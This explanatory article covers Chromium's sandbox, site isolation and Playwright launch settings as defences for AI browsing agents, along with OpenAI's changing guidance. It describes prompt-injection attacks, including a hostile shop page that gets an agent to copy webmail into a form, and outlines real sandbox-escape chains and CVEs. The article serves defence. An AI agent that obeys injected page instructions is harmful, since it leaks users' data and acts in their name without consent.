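# Chromium's sandbox and launch flags as defences for AI browsing agents

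## Browsing agents, Chromium's processes and two kinds of failure

A browsing agent is an AI model and its surrounding software that reads web pages and then clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task, such as comparing kettle prices, filling in an expenses form or booking a table. Many of these agents drive Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome and Microsoft builds Edge. Developers who set one up usually find the same advice, which is to keep the browser's sandbox on, give the browser no environment variables, disable extensions and restrict access to local files. The sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on the parts of the browser that handle web pages. Some of these precautions are launch flags, which are options that a program gives the browser as it starts, such as `--disable-extensions`.

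How much Chromium's sandbox and launch flags help depends on the kind of failure. An attacker can exploit a bug in the browser to run code on the machine, or write a web page that tricks the agent into misusing a browser that is working correctly. These attacks call for different defences, and people can easily assume that a setting that deals with one also deals with the other.

### The agent loop

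The model in a browsing agent has no direct connection to the browser. The developer's own program sits between them. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, the exchange runs like this:

1. The program sends the user's task to the model.
2. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click at certain coordinates.
3. The program carries out the actions in order.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
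5. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions.

The nine kinds of action are click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait and take a screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes the same loop with 17 finer-grained tools. An automation library such as Playwright, Puppeteer or Selenium, which lets a program start and control a browser, turns an instruction like "click here" into an actual click.

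Screenshots are only one way to show the model a page. In OpenAI's set-up recipes, a developer's own tool may instead return the visible text or find a button by its name in the page's code. Some set-ups also let the model write and run short scripts against the browser. Anthropic's quick-start example includes a command-line tool and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard. What the agent can do therefore depends on all its tools, and the browser may be the least dangerous of them.

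Step 4 is the important part of the loop for security, because whatever a website's owner puts on a page ends up in the model's input alongside the user's task. The program labels the screenshot as the result of an action, but the model still has to interpret the words in it. OpenAI tells developers to treat page text, PDFs, emails and chats as untrusted, and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. This is sound advice, but a model can fail to follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes obeys commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained the model to resist such commands and runs classifiers over the screenshots, but it still tells developers to keep the model away from sensitive data.

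To catch a bad action, a person has to approve each action before it runs, rather than each turn of the loop. Both companies' models can return several actions at once, and Anthropic points out that a batch can complete a multistep operation within a single turn.

### Chromium's processes and their rights

According to Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture*, around 2006 one bug in the code that draws web pages could crash a whole browser with every open tab. Chromium's designers therefore split the browser into processes, which are programs that the operating system runs separately, each with its own memory. The split also lets Chromium give each process different rights, and four kinds of process matter here.

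| Process | What it does | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Draws the windows and address bar, manages files and profiles, starts the other processes | None |
| Renderer | Interprets a page's HTML and runs its scripts | Strongest |
| GPU | Draws graphics on behalf of the other processes | Weaker, and none on desktop Linux |
| Network | Sends and receives web traffic | Weaker, and none on Windows or Linux |

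The browser process runs with the user's rights, so it can open any file the user can open. It also handles the profile, the directory that holds cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. A renderer, by contrast, reaches the internet only through the network process, and the operating system restricts its access to files. When it needs something more, it sends a message to a more privileged process, which can deny the request.

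The last column of the table combines two accounts that do not quite agree. Chromium's *Security for Agents* (here, agents are AI systems that look for bugs in Chromium) describes every process except the browser process as sandboxed, with weaker sandboxes for the GPU and network processes. This overstates the protection on Linux. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for version 128, lists the network process as unsandboxed on Windows, Linux and Android, and the GPU process as unsandboxed on Android and desktop Linux. Chromium's *features.cc* (2017), a source file that sets some of these defaults, still leaves the network sandbox off in version 139 everywhere but macOS and Fuchsia, a smaller Google operating system. Many browsing agents run in Linux containers. Unless their developers have checked their own version, they should assume that an attacker who takes over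 the network or GPU process gets the rights of the account that started the browser.

Chromium also separates websites from one another. On desktop systems it locks each renderer to a single site, roughly one registered domain such as example.com, and the browser process checks each renderer's requests against that lock. If the renderer for a shop's site requests the mail site's cookies, it should get nothing. This is called site isolation, and Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes it as a defence against an attacker who already controls a renderer.

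### The same-origin rule

Site isolation backs up an older rule that a script from one origin generally may not read content from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so `http://example.com` and `https://example.com` are different origins. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) recorded the rule after browsers had converged on it. Under this rule, scripts from a malicious site open in one tab cannot read the mail in a mailbox open in another.

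A page may still send requests to other origins, show their images and display their pages in a frame. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that a ban on sending would also ban links from one site to another. Allowing it, however, enables a class of attack in which a hostile page triggers a request to an honest site.

The rule applies to scripts but not to users, who can read a message in one tab and paste it into a form in another. An agent that operates the browser through clicks and keystrokes can do the same.

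### One hostile shop, two attacks

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the price of a kettle at three online shops, and an attacker runs one of them. The browser is also signed in to the user's webmail.

In one version of the attack, a script on the shop's page triggers a bug in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine. The bug corrupts the renderer's memory and lets the attacker run their own machine code there. The renderer is now compromised, which Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* defines as an attacker being able to run arbitrary native code inside the renderer's sandbox. The attack doesn't involve the model, which may receive an ordinary screenshot with a price in it. It would also have worked against a person who opened the same page in the same browser.

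The attacker can now do whatever the renderer can, which should be little. The attacker's code can forge messages to the browser process, but Chromium is designed to deny it other sites' cookies, passwords and stored data. To read the user's mail or a file on the disk, the attacker normally needs a second bug. The Chromium project sorts the usual candidates into bugs in other processes that a renderer can message and bugs in the operating system that code can reach from inside the renderer's sandbox. The damage depends on process privileges, meaning what the captured process may do and how hard it is to move from it to a process that may do more.

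In the other version, the page contains no exploit. A sentence under the price says that members get a discount if they paste their latest order confirmation from their email into the box below. The model treats this as part of its task and returns clicks and typing, which the automation library carries out. The mail site receives a valid cookie and shows the inbox, and the agent copies the message into the shop's form. In this technique, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker places text in a page, file or message so that a model treats it as an instruction.

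The browser worked as designed. Every process stayed within its permissions, and the same-origin rule held because the shop's script never read the mail site. The agent read the text and carried it from one site to the other, so a flawless sandbox would not have prevented this. The damage depends on the authority that the user or developer gave the agent. If the browser had not been signed in to the mail account, the same sentence would have led the agent to a login page.

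An agent in this state is a misdirected agent, meaning that it follows an attacker's instructions using only functions that the browser allows. The term also covers harmful mistakes that involve no attacker, such as ordering three kettles when the user wanted only a price. The limits on the agent's authority also cap the damage from these mistakes.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI agents and carried out an attack similar to the mail theft. Their malicious page displayed a page from another origin in a frame and contained text telling the agent to include that frame in its summary, then type the summary into a form that submits itself. They completed the theft on one browser, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. On Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, they established only that the preconditions exist,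 so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. They conclude that in such browsers the same-origin rule is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Parker (2025), one of Google's security staff, takes a similar view in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writing that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control can effectively bypass site isolation, with potentially severe consequences in a local browser with logged-in sites.

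The division also shows up in what Chromium's developers accept as a security bug. They accept code execution in a renderer, but not a crafted prompt that gets Chromium's AI features to produce harmful output, or any attack that assumes a remote debugging connection to the browser. Playwright and Puppeteer control Chromium through that debugging interface. Parker notes that Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the security boundaries around Chrome's own agent, but the offer covers only Google's product. Someone who builds an agent from Playwright and a stock copy of Chromium should not expect a browser update to fix a misdirected agent.

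One attack can combine both failures, as when injected text sends an agent to a page that carries an exploit. If the agent has a command line or a script runtime, the attacker may not need an exploit, because the agent can run the attacker's code itself. For that reason, OpenAI recommends running model-written scripts in a disposable container or virtual machine, separate from the program that holds the API credentials.

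### What an attacker may want

Files on the host machine, such as documents, source code and private keys, are the obvious target. A compromised renderer should not be able to open them. Chromium's threat model includes this aim for local addresses such as `file://`, but its "protection techniques" section contains only a note that two developers need to research the matter. This gap in the documentation doesn't prove that the browser lacks protection. A misdirected agent might open a local file in a tab or attach it to an upload form, if the set-up permits.

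Secrets in environment variables attract less attention. A program inherits these named values from the program that started it, and developers often keep API keys in them. A web page can't ordinarily read them, so they matter most once an attacker is running code outside the renderer's sandbox. An agent with a command-line tool can use one short command to print the variables that the tool inherits.

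After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a cookie and treats whoever presents it as the user. An attacker who controls the browser process can copy these cookies and use them elsewhere. A misdirected agent can act as the user without copying them, because the browser attaches a site's cookies to every request it makes to that site. Anthropic warns that working inside applications that require a login raises the risk from prompt injection.

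A browser on an office machine can also reach an internal network that outsiders cannot, including staff wikis, test servers and the router's settings page. Barth's opening example of an attack the same-origin rule should prevent is a malicious site's script reading a document from a server behind a firewall. But an agent can visit that server itself and read the page. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI therefore suggests egress rules, which are set on the network outside the browser and allow only the destinations the task requires.

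Finally, an attacker may want the agent to act in the user's name, by sending a message, buying something, deleting data or creating a new API key. This can harm the user even if no secret leaves the machine. OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask immediately before any such action, and also before typing sensitive data into a form or visiting a web address that contains it. This strictness is right because a page's script can read a form field before anyone presses "submit", and a web address reaches the server as soon as the browser opens it.

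## The launch settings OpenAI published for browsing agents

The usual advice on sandboxes, environment variables, extensions and files closely matches a few lines of code that OpenAI published in 2025. They appeared in the guide to `computer-use-preview`, an early model for operating browsers and desktops, and an unofficial copy on HackMD, a note-sharing site, preserves them. In Python, the program starts Chromium through Playwright roughly as follows (the comments are not OpenAI's):

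```python
chromium.launch(
    headless=False,          # open a visible window
    chromium_sandbox=True,   # turn on Chromium's sandbox
    env={},                  # pass no environment variables
    args=["--disable-extensions", "--disable-file-system"],
)
```

The program then opens Bing and waits ten seconds. Above the code, OpenAI warned that running an automation library locally can pose security risks. It recommended using a sandboxed environment, passing an empty `env` object, and setting flags to disable extensions and the file system.

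"Sandboxed environment" could mean Chromium's own sandbox, which the code turns on, or a container or virtual machine around the whole browser, which the code doesn't provide. Chromium's sandbox confines a compromised renderer, and outer isolation limits what an attacker can reach after escaping that sandbox, so a developer has reason to use both.

### What Playwright does without each setting

Playwright has defaults of its own, so some lines of the sample change a great deal and one changes almost nothing.

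| Setting | Value in the 2025 sample | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `chromium_sandbox` | True | Chromium runs without its sandbox |
| `env` | Empty | The browser gets all of Playwright's environment variables |
| `--disable-extensions` | Present | Playwright adds the flag anyway |
| `--disable-file-system` | Present | Chromium's normal behaviour applies |
| `headless` | False | The browser runs without a visible window |

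The sandbox line matters most. Playwright's *BrowserType*, the reference page for these options, gives the sandbox option's default as false. If a developer writes a plain `chromium.launch()`, a hostile page therefore needs only one bug, instead of two, to reach the user's files. This default is reasonable for Playwright's usual use, testing a website that the developer wrote, but bad for an agent that routinely opens strangers' pages.

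Puppeteer developers who turn off the sandbox tend to do so by adding the `--no-sandbox` flag. According to Puppeteer Guide's *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox*, many online code examples include this flag, and AI coding agents can generate it too. A reviewer can spot the flag more easily than the missing line that leaves the sandbox off in Playwright.

The correct launch setting may not be enough to enable Chromium's sandbox in a container. Playwright's *Docker* page says that the official image runs browsers as root by default, which makes the sandbox unavailable. Playwright recommends against using this image to visit untrusted websites.

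The `--disable-extensions` flag is close to redundant. Playwright already included it in its default Chromium flags by April 2025, as the source code in Playwright's *chore: allow running manifest v2 extensions for a little longer* shows. According to Playwright's *Chrome extensions*, extensions also need a persistent context, which is a browser session that keeps its profile in a directory the developer has chosen. OpenAI's sample uses an ordinary launch instead.

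Repeating the flag does no harm, and it matters if someone sets `ignore_default_args` to true, because Playwright then drops its default flags and uses only those in `args`. The documentation labels this option dangerous.

The `--disable-extensions` flag also doesn't disable every extension. *Edge Flags for Tooling*, a list of launch flags for people who build automation and testing tools, describes a separate flag, `--disable-component-extensions-with-background-pages`, for some built-in extensions that `--disable-extensions` doesn't affect.

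Playwright has no launch option for file-system access, so nothing replaces `--disable-file-system` if a developer omits it. The flag turns off a storage interface for web pages, not the browser's access to the disk, so omitting it matters less than its name suggests.

None of these settings applies to a browser that is already running. Playwright can attach to one through its `connect_over_cdp` method, which takes an address, optional headers and two timing values but has no parameter for the sandbox, the environment or extensions. An agent that attaches to a user's open Chrome therefore gets the browser as the user started it, including its extensions.

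### What an empty environment protects

In a Playwright set-up, the agent program inherits copies of environment variables such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` from the developer's terminal. It passes them to Playwright, which passes them to Chromium's browser process. The browser process can then pass them to the processes it starts.

The `env` option sets which environment variables Playwright passes to the browser. By default, Playwright passes every variable it received (`process.env`). With `env={}`, it passes none.

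Developers keep API keys in environment variables so that the keys stay out of source code they may share or publish, and so that the same program can use a test key on a laptop and a live key on a server. In its current guide, OpenAI asks the reader to create an API key, export it as an environment variable, and run a script that both calls the API and launches Chromium. OpenAI's library reads the key from the environment, so the key doesn't appear in the script. Without `env={}`, Chromium would receive a copy of the key, which it doesn't need. On a company's server, it might also receive the database password.

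The browser doesn't offer these variables to a page's scripts, so the hostile kettle shop would have to exploit a bug first.

How much the empty environment helps after that depends on where the attacker's code is running. If it is still inside a sandboxed renderer, an empty environment leaves no API key there for it to read. A process keeps its environment variables in its own memory, and the sandbox doesn't hide that memory from code running in the same process. If Chromium had passed the key down to the renderer, the attacker could read it without a sandbox escape and send it to the shop's own server in an ordinary web request.

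Emptying the browser's environment helps much less once the attacker is outside the sandbox, or if the developer never turned the sandbox on. Puppeteer Guide warns that an attacker may then obtain any data or environment variables from the place where the browser runs. On Linux, a file under `/proc` lists the environment variables each process started with, and programs running under the same account can normally open it. The attacker can therefore read the API key from the agent program that launched the browser. To prevent this, the developer has to run the agent program and the browser under different accounts or, better, put a container or virtual machine between them.

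Setting `env={}` also has no effect on an agent's command-line tool, because the agent program usually starts that tool itself. The developer must empty the tool's environment separately.

Scripts that the model writes carry the same risk, and they are becoming more common. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code that operates the browser or desktop rather than return clicks one by one. If the agent program ran such a script inside its own process, the script could read the API key. Developers sometimes try to confine scripts with Node.js's `vm` module or a cut-down set of Python functions, but OpenAI points out that neither is a security boundary. In OpenAI's desktop example, only the program on the host machine reads the API key, and the Linux desktop that the model operates gets no host files or credentials.

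A script that can reach Playwright could also start a second browser with the sandbox off. The launch settings apply only to the browser that the developer launched, so the script must be isolated in a way that works even if it doesn't use them.

### An empty environment can stop a visible browser

The 2025 sample launches the browser with a visible window and an empty environment, two settings that can conflict on Linux.

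Many Linux desktops use the X Window System, in which a program finds the screen through a variable called `DISPLAY`. Mintlify's *Unable to Open X Display When Running Google Chrome on Ubuntu* describes how Chrome exits with the error "Missing X server or $DISPLAY" when that variable or the display itself is missing. OpenAI's sample should fail in the same way on these desktops, because `env={}` removes `DISPLAY` along with the API keys. Windows and macOS don't rely on this variable to open a browser window.

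A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, seems to have had a similar problem. In the forum thread *Agent CLI with chrome-devtools-mcp using chrome in headless mode broken*, the user's agent could not start Chrome on Linux even though a check in the shell showed that `DISPLAY` was set. Someone who had not reproduced the fault replied that the variable might have reached the shell but not the separate program that launches Chrome. They proposed passing `DISPLAY` and `XAUTHORITY` by name. `XAUTHORITY` points to the file that lets a program connect to the display.

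The same fix suits OpenAI's sample. A developer can write `env={"DISPLAY": ":0"}`, with the right display number, and add `XAUTHORITY` if the display requires it. Deleting the `env` line also removes the error, but it gives the browser every secret in the environment. In its 2025 guide, OpenAI already used the narrower approach for a desktop in a container, setting `DISPLAY=:99` when starting the container and again for each mouse click.

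Under X, a program can generally watch the keystrokes and screen contents of other programs on the same display, so an attacker who escapes the browser's sandbox might record what the user types elsewhere. Running the browser alone on a virtual display avoids this. Mintlify recommends one called Xvfb for machines without a screen, but it works just as well on machines with one.

By November 2026, the Python examples in OpenAI's main guide no longer had this conflict. They leave out the `headless` option, so Playwright uses its default and opens no window. The model still gets its screenshots because Chromium can render a page without displaying it. Anyone who wants to watch the agent and step in needs a different setup, and OpenAI offers a separate booking demo for that.

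### How the advice changed by November 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI's list of precautions for local browsers still had three lines, but the wording had changed. It now told developers to run the browser in an isolated environment, which points more clearly to a container or virtual machine. It still advised passing an empty `env` object. The last line became "Disable extensions and local file-system access where possible" and no longer mentioned flags. OpenAI kept all three lines in its November 2026 set-up recipes.

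"Where possible" is more accurate than the old wording, because `--disable-file-system` does so little. But the new line doesn't explain how developers can meet the goal it sets. The list also omits Chromium's sandbox, which Playwright turns off by default. A developer who follows all three lines and writes a new `launch()` call in Playwright will therefore still run the browser without the sandbox.

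The Python code in the main guide is safer than the list in that respect. Both programs that OpenAI published there in November 2026 launch Chromium with `chromium_sandbox=True` and `env={}`, and neither includes the two flags from 2025. Omitting the extensions flag should make no difference, since Playwright supplies it. Omitting the file flag means that a developer who copies the code gets no browser-level restriction on local files, though the 2025 restriction was weak.

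The larger change is in how the sample code treats the model's actions. In the 2025 guide, the function that handled them carried out any click, scroll or typing the model returned, without checking where a click landed or what the text contained. The API could return safety warnings alongside an action, but developers had to write the code to handle them.

One of the November 2026 programs shows the model a fictional parcel-pickup page and asks it to find the locker number. Its controls work as follows:

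1. The program blocks every network request from the page.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the action is a screenshot or a plain left click inside the "Show pickup details" control. It refuses anything else.
3. Just before clicking, it checks the position again, because the page may have changed since the first check.
4. It allows at most six requests to the model.
5. At the end, it looks at the page to see whether the details are open, and reports a failure if they aren't, whatever the model's answer was.

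In the other program, the model's task is to make a visitor badge. The model can read the page, type and click, but the program accepts only the name "Mira" in the name field and only clicks on the "Create badge" button.

These limits guard against a misdirected agent, which the 2025 launch settings did little to address. If the parcel page contained an instruction to open the user's webmail, the model could try to follow it but would fail, because the program has no action for visiting another address and would reject the keystrokes.

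These checks also work unusually well here because OpenAI wrote both pages. The parcel program checks where a click lands, and OpenAI knows what the control there does. On a hostile shop's page, the attacker decides what happens after a click on "Show details". A shopping agent must also visit several sites and type into search boxes, so its developer has to allow far more than one button and one name. The examples show where to put the checks, but a developer with a real task still has to decide what they should permit, which is the hard part.

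The written advice moved in the same direction. In 2025 OpenAI discouraged developers from trusting the preview model in fully authenticated environments or with high-stakes tasks, but its instructions for setting up a local browser covered only the browser. In the June 2026 instructions, OpenAI first asks developers to decide which sites, accounts and actions the agent may reach, and tells them to treat its access to websites as "a security boundary, not a convenience feature". By November, OpenAI was also asking developers to limit steps, time or cost, and to enforce its safety rules in their own program as well as in the model's instructions. A model influenced by injected text may ignore an instruction, but it can't override code that rejects the action.

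The confirmation rules in OpenAI's recipes also provide some of the protection that the two flags seemed to provide. The agent must ask the user immediately before installing an extension, but the user can approve a file upload in the original request. A developer who relies on that approval should make sure it names the file, since "you may upload files" would also cover a private key that a hostile page asks for.

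Anthropic's warnings about sensitive data and logged-in applications have a similar emphasis.

Some developers will never write a launch call, because OpenAI now describes connections to browsers and desktops hosted by other companies, including Browserbase and E2B, and offers a browser that it hosts itself. A hosted browser keeps an attacker away from the developer's files and environment variables, unless the developer sends those to the host. The provider starts the browser, so the developer has to find out from the provider whether Chromium's sandbox is on. For hosted sessions, OpenAI advises developers to use the provider's network rules to limit which sites the browser can reach, set a time limit, and close the session even if the task fails. A session left open may still be logged in to the user's accounts.

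## A hostile page takes over its renderer: what the sandbox stops and how it has been escaped

Chromium's sandbox matters once a page has exploited a bug and an attacker's code is running in the renderer, as when the hostile kettle shop attacked V8. It makes no visible difference while an agent visits harmless pages.

### From a bug in V8 to code in the renderer

V8 translates a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. Its compilers speed this code up by leaving out checks that seem unnecessary. For instance, if a compiler's analysis finds that a script will never go past the end of an array, the compiler can drop the test that each access falls inside the array. If the analysis is wrong, the script can read or overwrite whatever lies next to the array in memory. Attackers look for scripts that cause such errors.

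Corrupting memory in this way may not be enough to take over the renderer. V8 keeps the objects that scripts use in a reserved area of memory and is designed to confine any corruption to that area. Chromium's developers call this the V8 sandbox. Despite the name, it only separates areas of memory within one process, whereas the Chromium sandbox restricts what the whole process can do to the rest of the machine. The `--no-sandbox` flag turns off the Chromium sandbox but not the V8 sandbox.

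In August 2026 XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, got past both. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, describes the attack as a chain of three bugs, and an Italian news report, IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI*, explains what caused them:

1. Maglev, one of V8's compilers, mishandled certain number objects. A script could therefore get past an array's limits and change memory inside the V8 sandbox.
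2. The decoder for animated WebP images used the dimensions of one image while decoding the pixels of another. It wrote past the end of its buffer, into memory outside the V8 sandbox, and XBOW used this to run its own code in the renderer.
3. A bug in Crashpad, the component that collects information about crashes, let XBOW run code outside the Chromium sandbox.

If the Chromium sandbox had been off, XBOW would have needed only the bugs in Maglev and the image decoder. Even with the sandbox on, some attackers need fewer bugs than XBOW used. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* gives the usual minimum as two, one to run code in a sandboxed process and one to escape the sandbox.

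Criminals and spies also exploit bugs that let them run code only inside the sandbox. In June 2026 Google patched CVE-2026-11645 (a CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue) after attackers began exploiting it. *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a crafted page could use the flaw to run code inside a sandbox. In November Google patched another exploited flaw, CVE-2026-125350, in a library from 1999 that turns XML documents into web pages. Arni Hardarson, a security researcher credited with reporting it, explains in Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* that loading a crafted page could trigger the bug without the user installing or approving anything. The attacker's code would stay in the sandbox, so installing malware would generally require another flaw.

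Without the sandbox, either of these flaws could have given an attacker control of the account that runs the browser.

### The same code with and without the sandbox

Suppose the agent's browser runs on Linux and the kettle shop's code has taken over a renderer. The attacker's next steps depend heavily on the sandbox.

| What the attacker's code tries | Sandbox on | `--no-sandbox` |
|---|---|---|
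| Open a private key in the user's home directory | It sees an empty, read-only directory in place of the disk | It reads the key if the browser's account can |
| Start a command line | It finds no program to start | It starts one with the browser account's rights |
| Connect directly to the office router | It has no network connection of its own | It connects and reads the reply |
| Look for the agent program | It cannot see processes outside its sandbox | It can find the program and try to read its environment variables |
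| Read the webmail site's cookies | The browser process refuses the request | It can open the profile's cookie file on disk |

A developer who uses Playwright without setting `chromium_sandbox=True` also gets the configuration in the right-hand column. Pages load the same way with or without the sandbox, so neither the user nor the model is likely to detect that it is off.

Turning off the sandbox also makes site isolation much less useful. The renderers still run as separate processes, and the browser process still checks their requests for cookies, but an attacker can bypass that check by reading the cookie file directly if it is readable on the disk.

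Even with the sandbox on, the shop's code can send any data it finds to the shop's server through the network process, as any page can. Egress rules can restrict this traffic.

### Two layers on Linux

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a Linux program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers of restriction. Layer 1 removes access to resources that a system call could reach, and layer 2 limits which system calls the renderer can make.

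Layer 1 uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own version of part of the system. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the renderer gets a new process namespace, where it can't see other processes, and a new network namespace, where it can't reach the network directly. Chromium also changes the renderer's root directory to an empty one that it can't write to. A path such as `/home/anna/.ssh` then doesn't exist for the renderer, even though it still runs under Anna's account. Chromium also drops any special administrative powers that the renderer inherited.

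Setting up these restrictions originally required root, the Linux administrator account. Chromium therefore came with a small setuid helper, a program that starts with root's rights no matter which user runs it, usually installed at `/opt/google/chrome/chrome-sandbox`. The helper created the namespaces and the empty directory, then returned to the user's ordinary rights. A bug in such a helper could give an attacker root's rights.

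Since version 43, Chromium has used unprivileged user namespaces where the kernel supports them. These let an ordinary account create the other namespaces without a helper program that runs as root. Many containers block them, which is one reason developers turn the sandbox off.

Layer 2 is a filter called seccomp-BPF. Chromium gives the kernel a short program, and the kernel runs it each time the renderer makes a system call. The program can allow the call, reject it, or have the kernel send the renderer a signal. The renderer's own code can then return an error or pass the request to another process that is allowed to carry it out.

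The filter is needed because layer 1 doesn't protect the kernel. A renderer without access to files or the network can still make system calls, and a bug in how the kernel handles one could give an attacker control of the machine. Each call the filter blocks puts some kernel code out of the attacker's reach.

To block most calls without breaking features, Chromium's developers need a complete list of the calls that the renderer's code makes, including calls from libraries they didn't write. If they leave out a call that a rarely used feature needs, that feature can fail when a page uses it.

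A filter is also a poor replacement for layer 1. Linux presents information about running processes as files under `/proc`, so a filter that allows a process to open files might also allow it to interfere with another process. Chromium's developers say network access is also hard to restrict with a filter. Layer 1 handles both problems more simply by hiding other processes and the network from the sandboxed process.

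For anything else, the renderer sends requests to more privileged processes through a messaging system called Mojo. The code that receives these messages runs with more rights than the renderer, so a bug in it can let an attacker escape the sandbox.

The `--no-sandbox` flag turns off both layers, and Chromium's documentation describes it as an option for testing. `--disable-setuid-sandbox` turns off only the root helper, and `--disable-seccomp-filter-sandbox` turns off only the filter. On Linux, developers can open `chrome://sandbox` in a running browser to see which protections its renderers have. `chrome://gpu` lists the protections on the GPU process.

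### Windows and macOS

On Windows, Chromium relies mostly on Windows' existing permission checks. Every Windows process has an access token, a record of its user, groups and privileges, which Windows compares with a file's permissions before opening the file. Chromium starts each renderer with a token that has lost nearly all its rights, so the renderer cannot open the user's documents. It also places the renderer in a job object, a Windows feature for limiting processes, which prevents it from starting other programs. A renderer can still use some objects that a more privileged process has opened for it. To share such an object, the privileged process copies a handle to the renderer, which is a number that refers to an open file, process or thread. Both of the 2025 escapes described below came from mistakes in that copying.

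On macOS, Chromium uses Apple's Seatbelt to limit each kind of process to the files and system services listed in its profile. PWNAI Research's *CVE-2026-106378* describes a profile rule that was too broad. The GPU process needs WindowServer, the macOS service that draws windows, so its profile allowed the connection. But WindowServer also handles keyboard input, and the rule didn't limit what the GPU process could request once connected, so code in that process could type on the user's desktop. PWNAI's demonstration opened the Spotlight search bar and used it to start Calculator. PWNAI sells security testing and has an interest in dramatic findings, but anyone can check the rule in Chromium's public source code. To use this attack, a hostile page would first have to get its code into the GPU process.

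### What site isolation leaves within reach

The sandbox protects the machine from the renderer. It does less to protect the user's data on other websites, because a browser has to be able to fetch pages from those sites and send them cookies. Protecting that data is the job of site isolation.

The browser process checks a renderer's requests against its own records, since a compromised renderer can send false information. If the shop's renderer identifies itself as the webmail site and requests that site's saved password, the browser process looks up which page it actually loaded in that renderer. Chromium's threat model applies the same approach to cookies, stored data, and permissions such as microphone access. Under that model, a renderer also shouldn't be able to read the text or pixels of another site's frame, or cookies that its own site has marked as off limits to scripts.

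The attacker can still read the shop's own pages and anything the agent has typed into them, such as a delivery address or card number. A dishonest shop would receive these details anyway, so this matters more when an attacker has planted an exploit on an honest shop's page.

A site covers a whole registered domain, so `https://mail.example.com` and `https://forum.example.com` can also share a renderer. An exploit posted on the forum might therefore expose the mail.

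Some content from other sites remains readable too. Web pages can embed images and scripts from elsewhere, so that data has to enter their renderers. An ordinary script can display another site's image but can't read its pixels, whereas an attacker running native code can read them from the renderer's memory. Chromium filters out many responses that a page has no reason to embed, but by default the filter doesn't cover PNG images or files labelled `application/octet-stream`, a general label for downloads. If a mail site served attachments this way, an attacker who knew an attachment's address might be able to read it. Chromium advises websites to protect such files with the response header `Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy: same-origin`, or to check where each request came from.

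A compromised renderer may also be able to bypass a restriction on cookies. Websites can mark a login cookie as SameSite, which tells the browser not to attach it to certain requests that start on other sites. Chromium's threat model lists enforcing this rule against compromised renderers as unfinished. The shop's code might therefore be able to send the webmail site a request that carries the user's login cookie. It shouldn't be able to read the reply, but the request alone could do harm if, for example, it made the mail site change the user's forwarding address without any further check.

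If the agent's profile isn't signed in to the webmail, there is no login cookie to misuse.

### Two Windows escapes in 2025

In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected a series of infections that began with personalised links in emails. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* describes emails disguised as invitations to the Primakov Readings, a forum in Russia. They went to media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks, among others. Opening the link in Chrome or another Chromium-based browser on Windows was enough to infect the recipient's computer.

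The escape used CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in how Mojo copied Windows handles. Windows has special values called pseudo-handles, whose meaning depends on who uses them. The value -2, for example, means "the thread that is running now". When a renderer sent this value to the browser process to be copied, Windows resolved it to one of the browser process's own threads and created a real handle to that thread. The browser process then passed the handle back to the renderer. With that handle, the attackers could make the unsandboxed browser process run their code.

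Chromium already checked for -1, the pseudo-handle for the current process, but not for -2. Kaspersky calls the flaw a logical vulnerability because this step involved no memory corruption and each program ran as written. Firefox's developers then found a similar pattern in their own code and fixed it as CVE-2025-2857.

Google released the fix on 25 March 2025, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-164)* (2025). Google's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) lists Chrome on Windows before 134.0.6998.177 as affected. In the attacks that Kaspersky saw, users only had to open the page, although the entry mentions a "malicious file".

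Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that first let the attackers run code in the renderer, because the website had stopped serving it by the time the investigation began. In the later stages, the attackers installed spyware that recorded keystrokes and looked for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

An agent that reads a user's email and opens links could have followed one of these invitations as easily as a person. The website first ran a small calculation on the visitor's graphics system, which Kaspersky thinks was meant to exclude mail servers that scan links automatically. An agent driving a full browser on the user's own Windows laptop would probably have passed this check.

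Less than a month after the fix, a researcher known as Micky reported another handle flaw in Mojo, CVE-2025-4609. Kovacs writes in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* that Micky's exploit escaped the sandbox and ran a system command in 70–80% of attempts. Google called the flaw a "very complex logic bug" and paid the maximum reward, $250,000. Its largest reward in 2024 had been $110,000.

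Micky reported the flaw on 22 April 2025, and Google released a fix 22 days later, on 14 May (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-274)*, 2025). The flaw affected Chrome on Windows before version 136.0.7103.113, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025). In an August 2025 assessment included in that record, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation. CISA had added the earlier flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities two days after Google fixed it.

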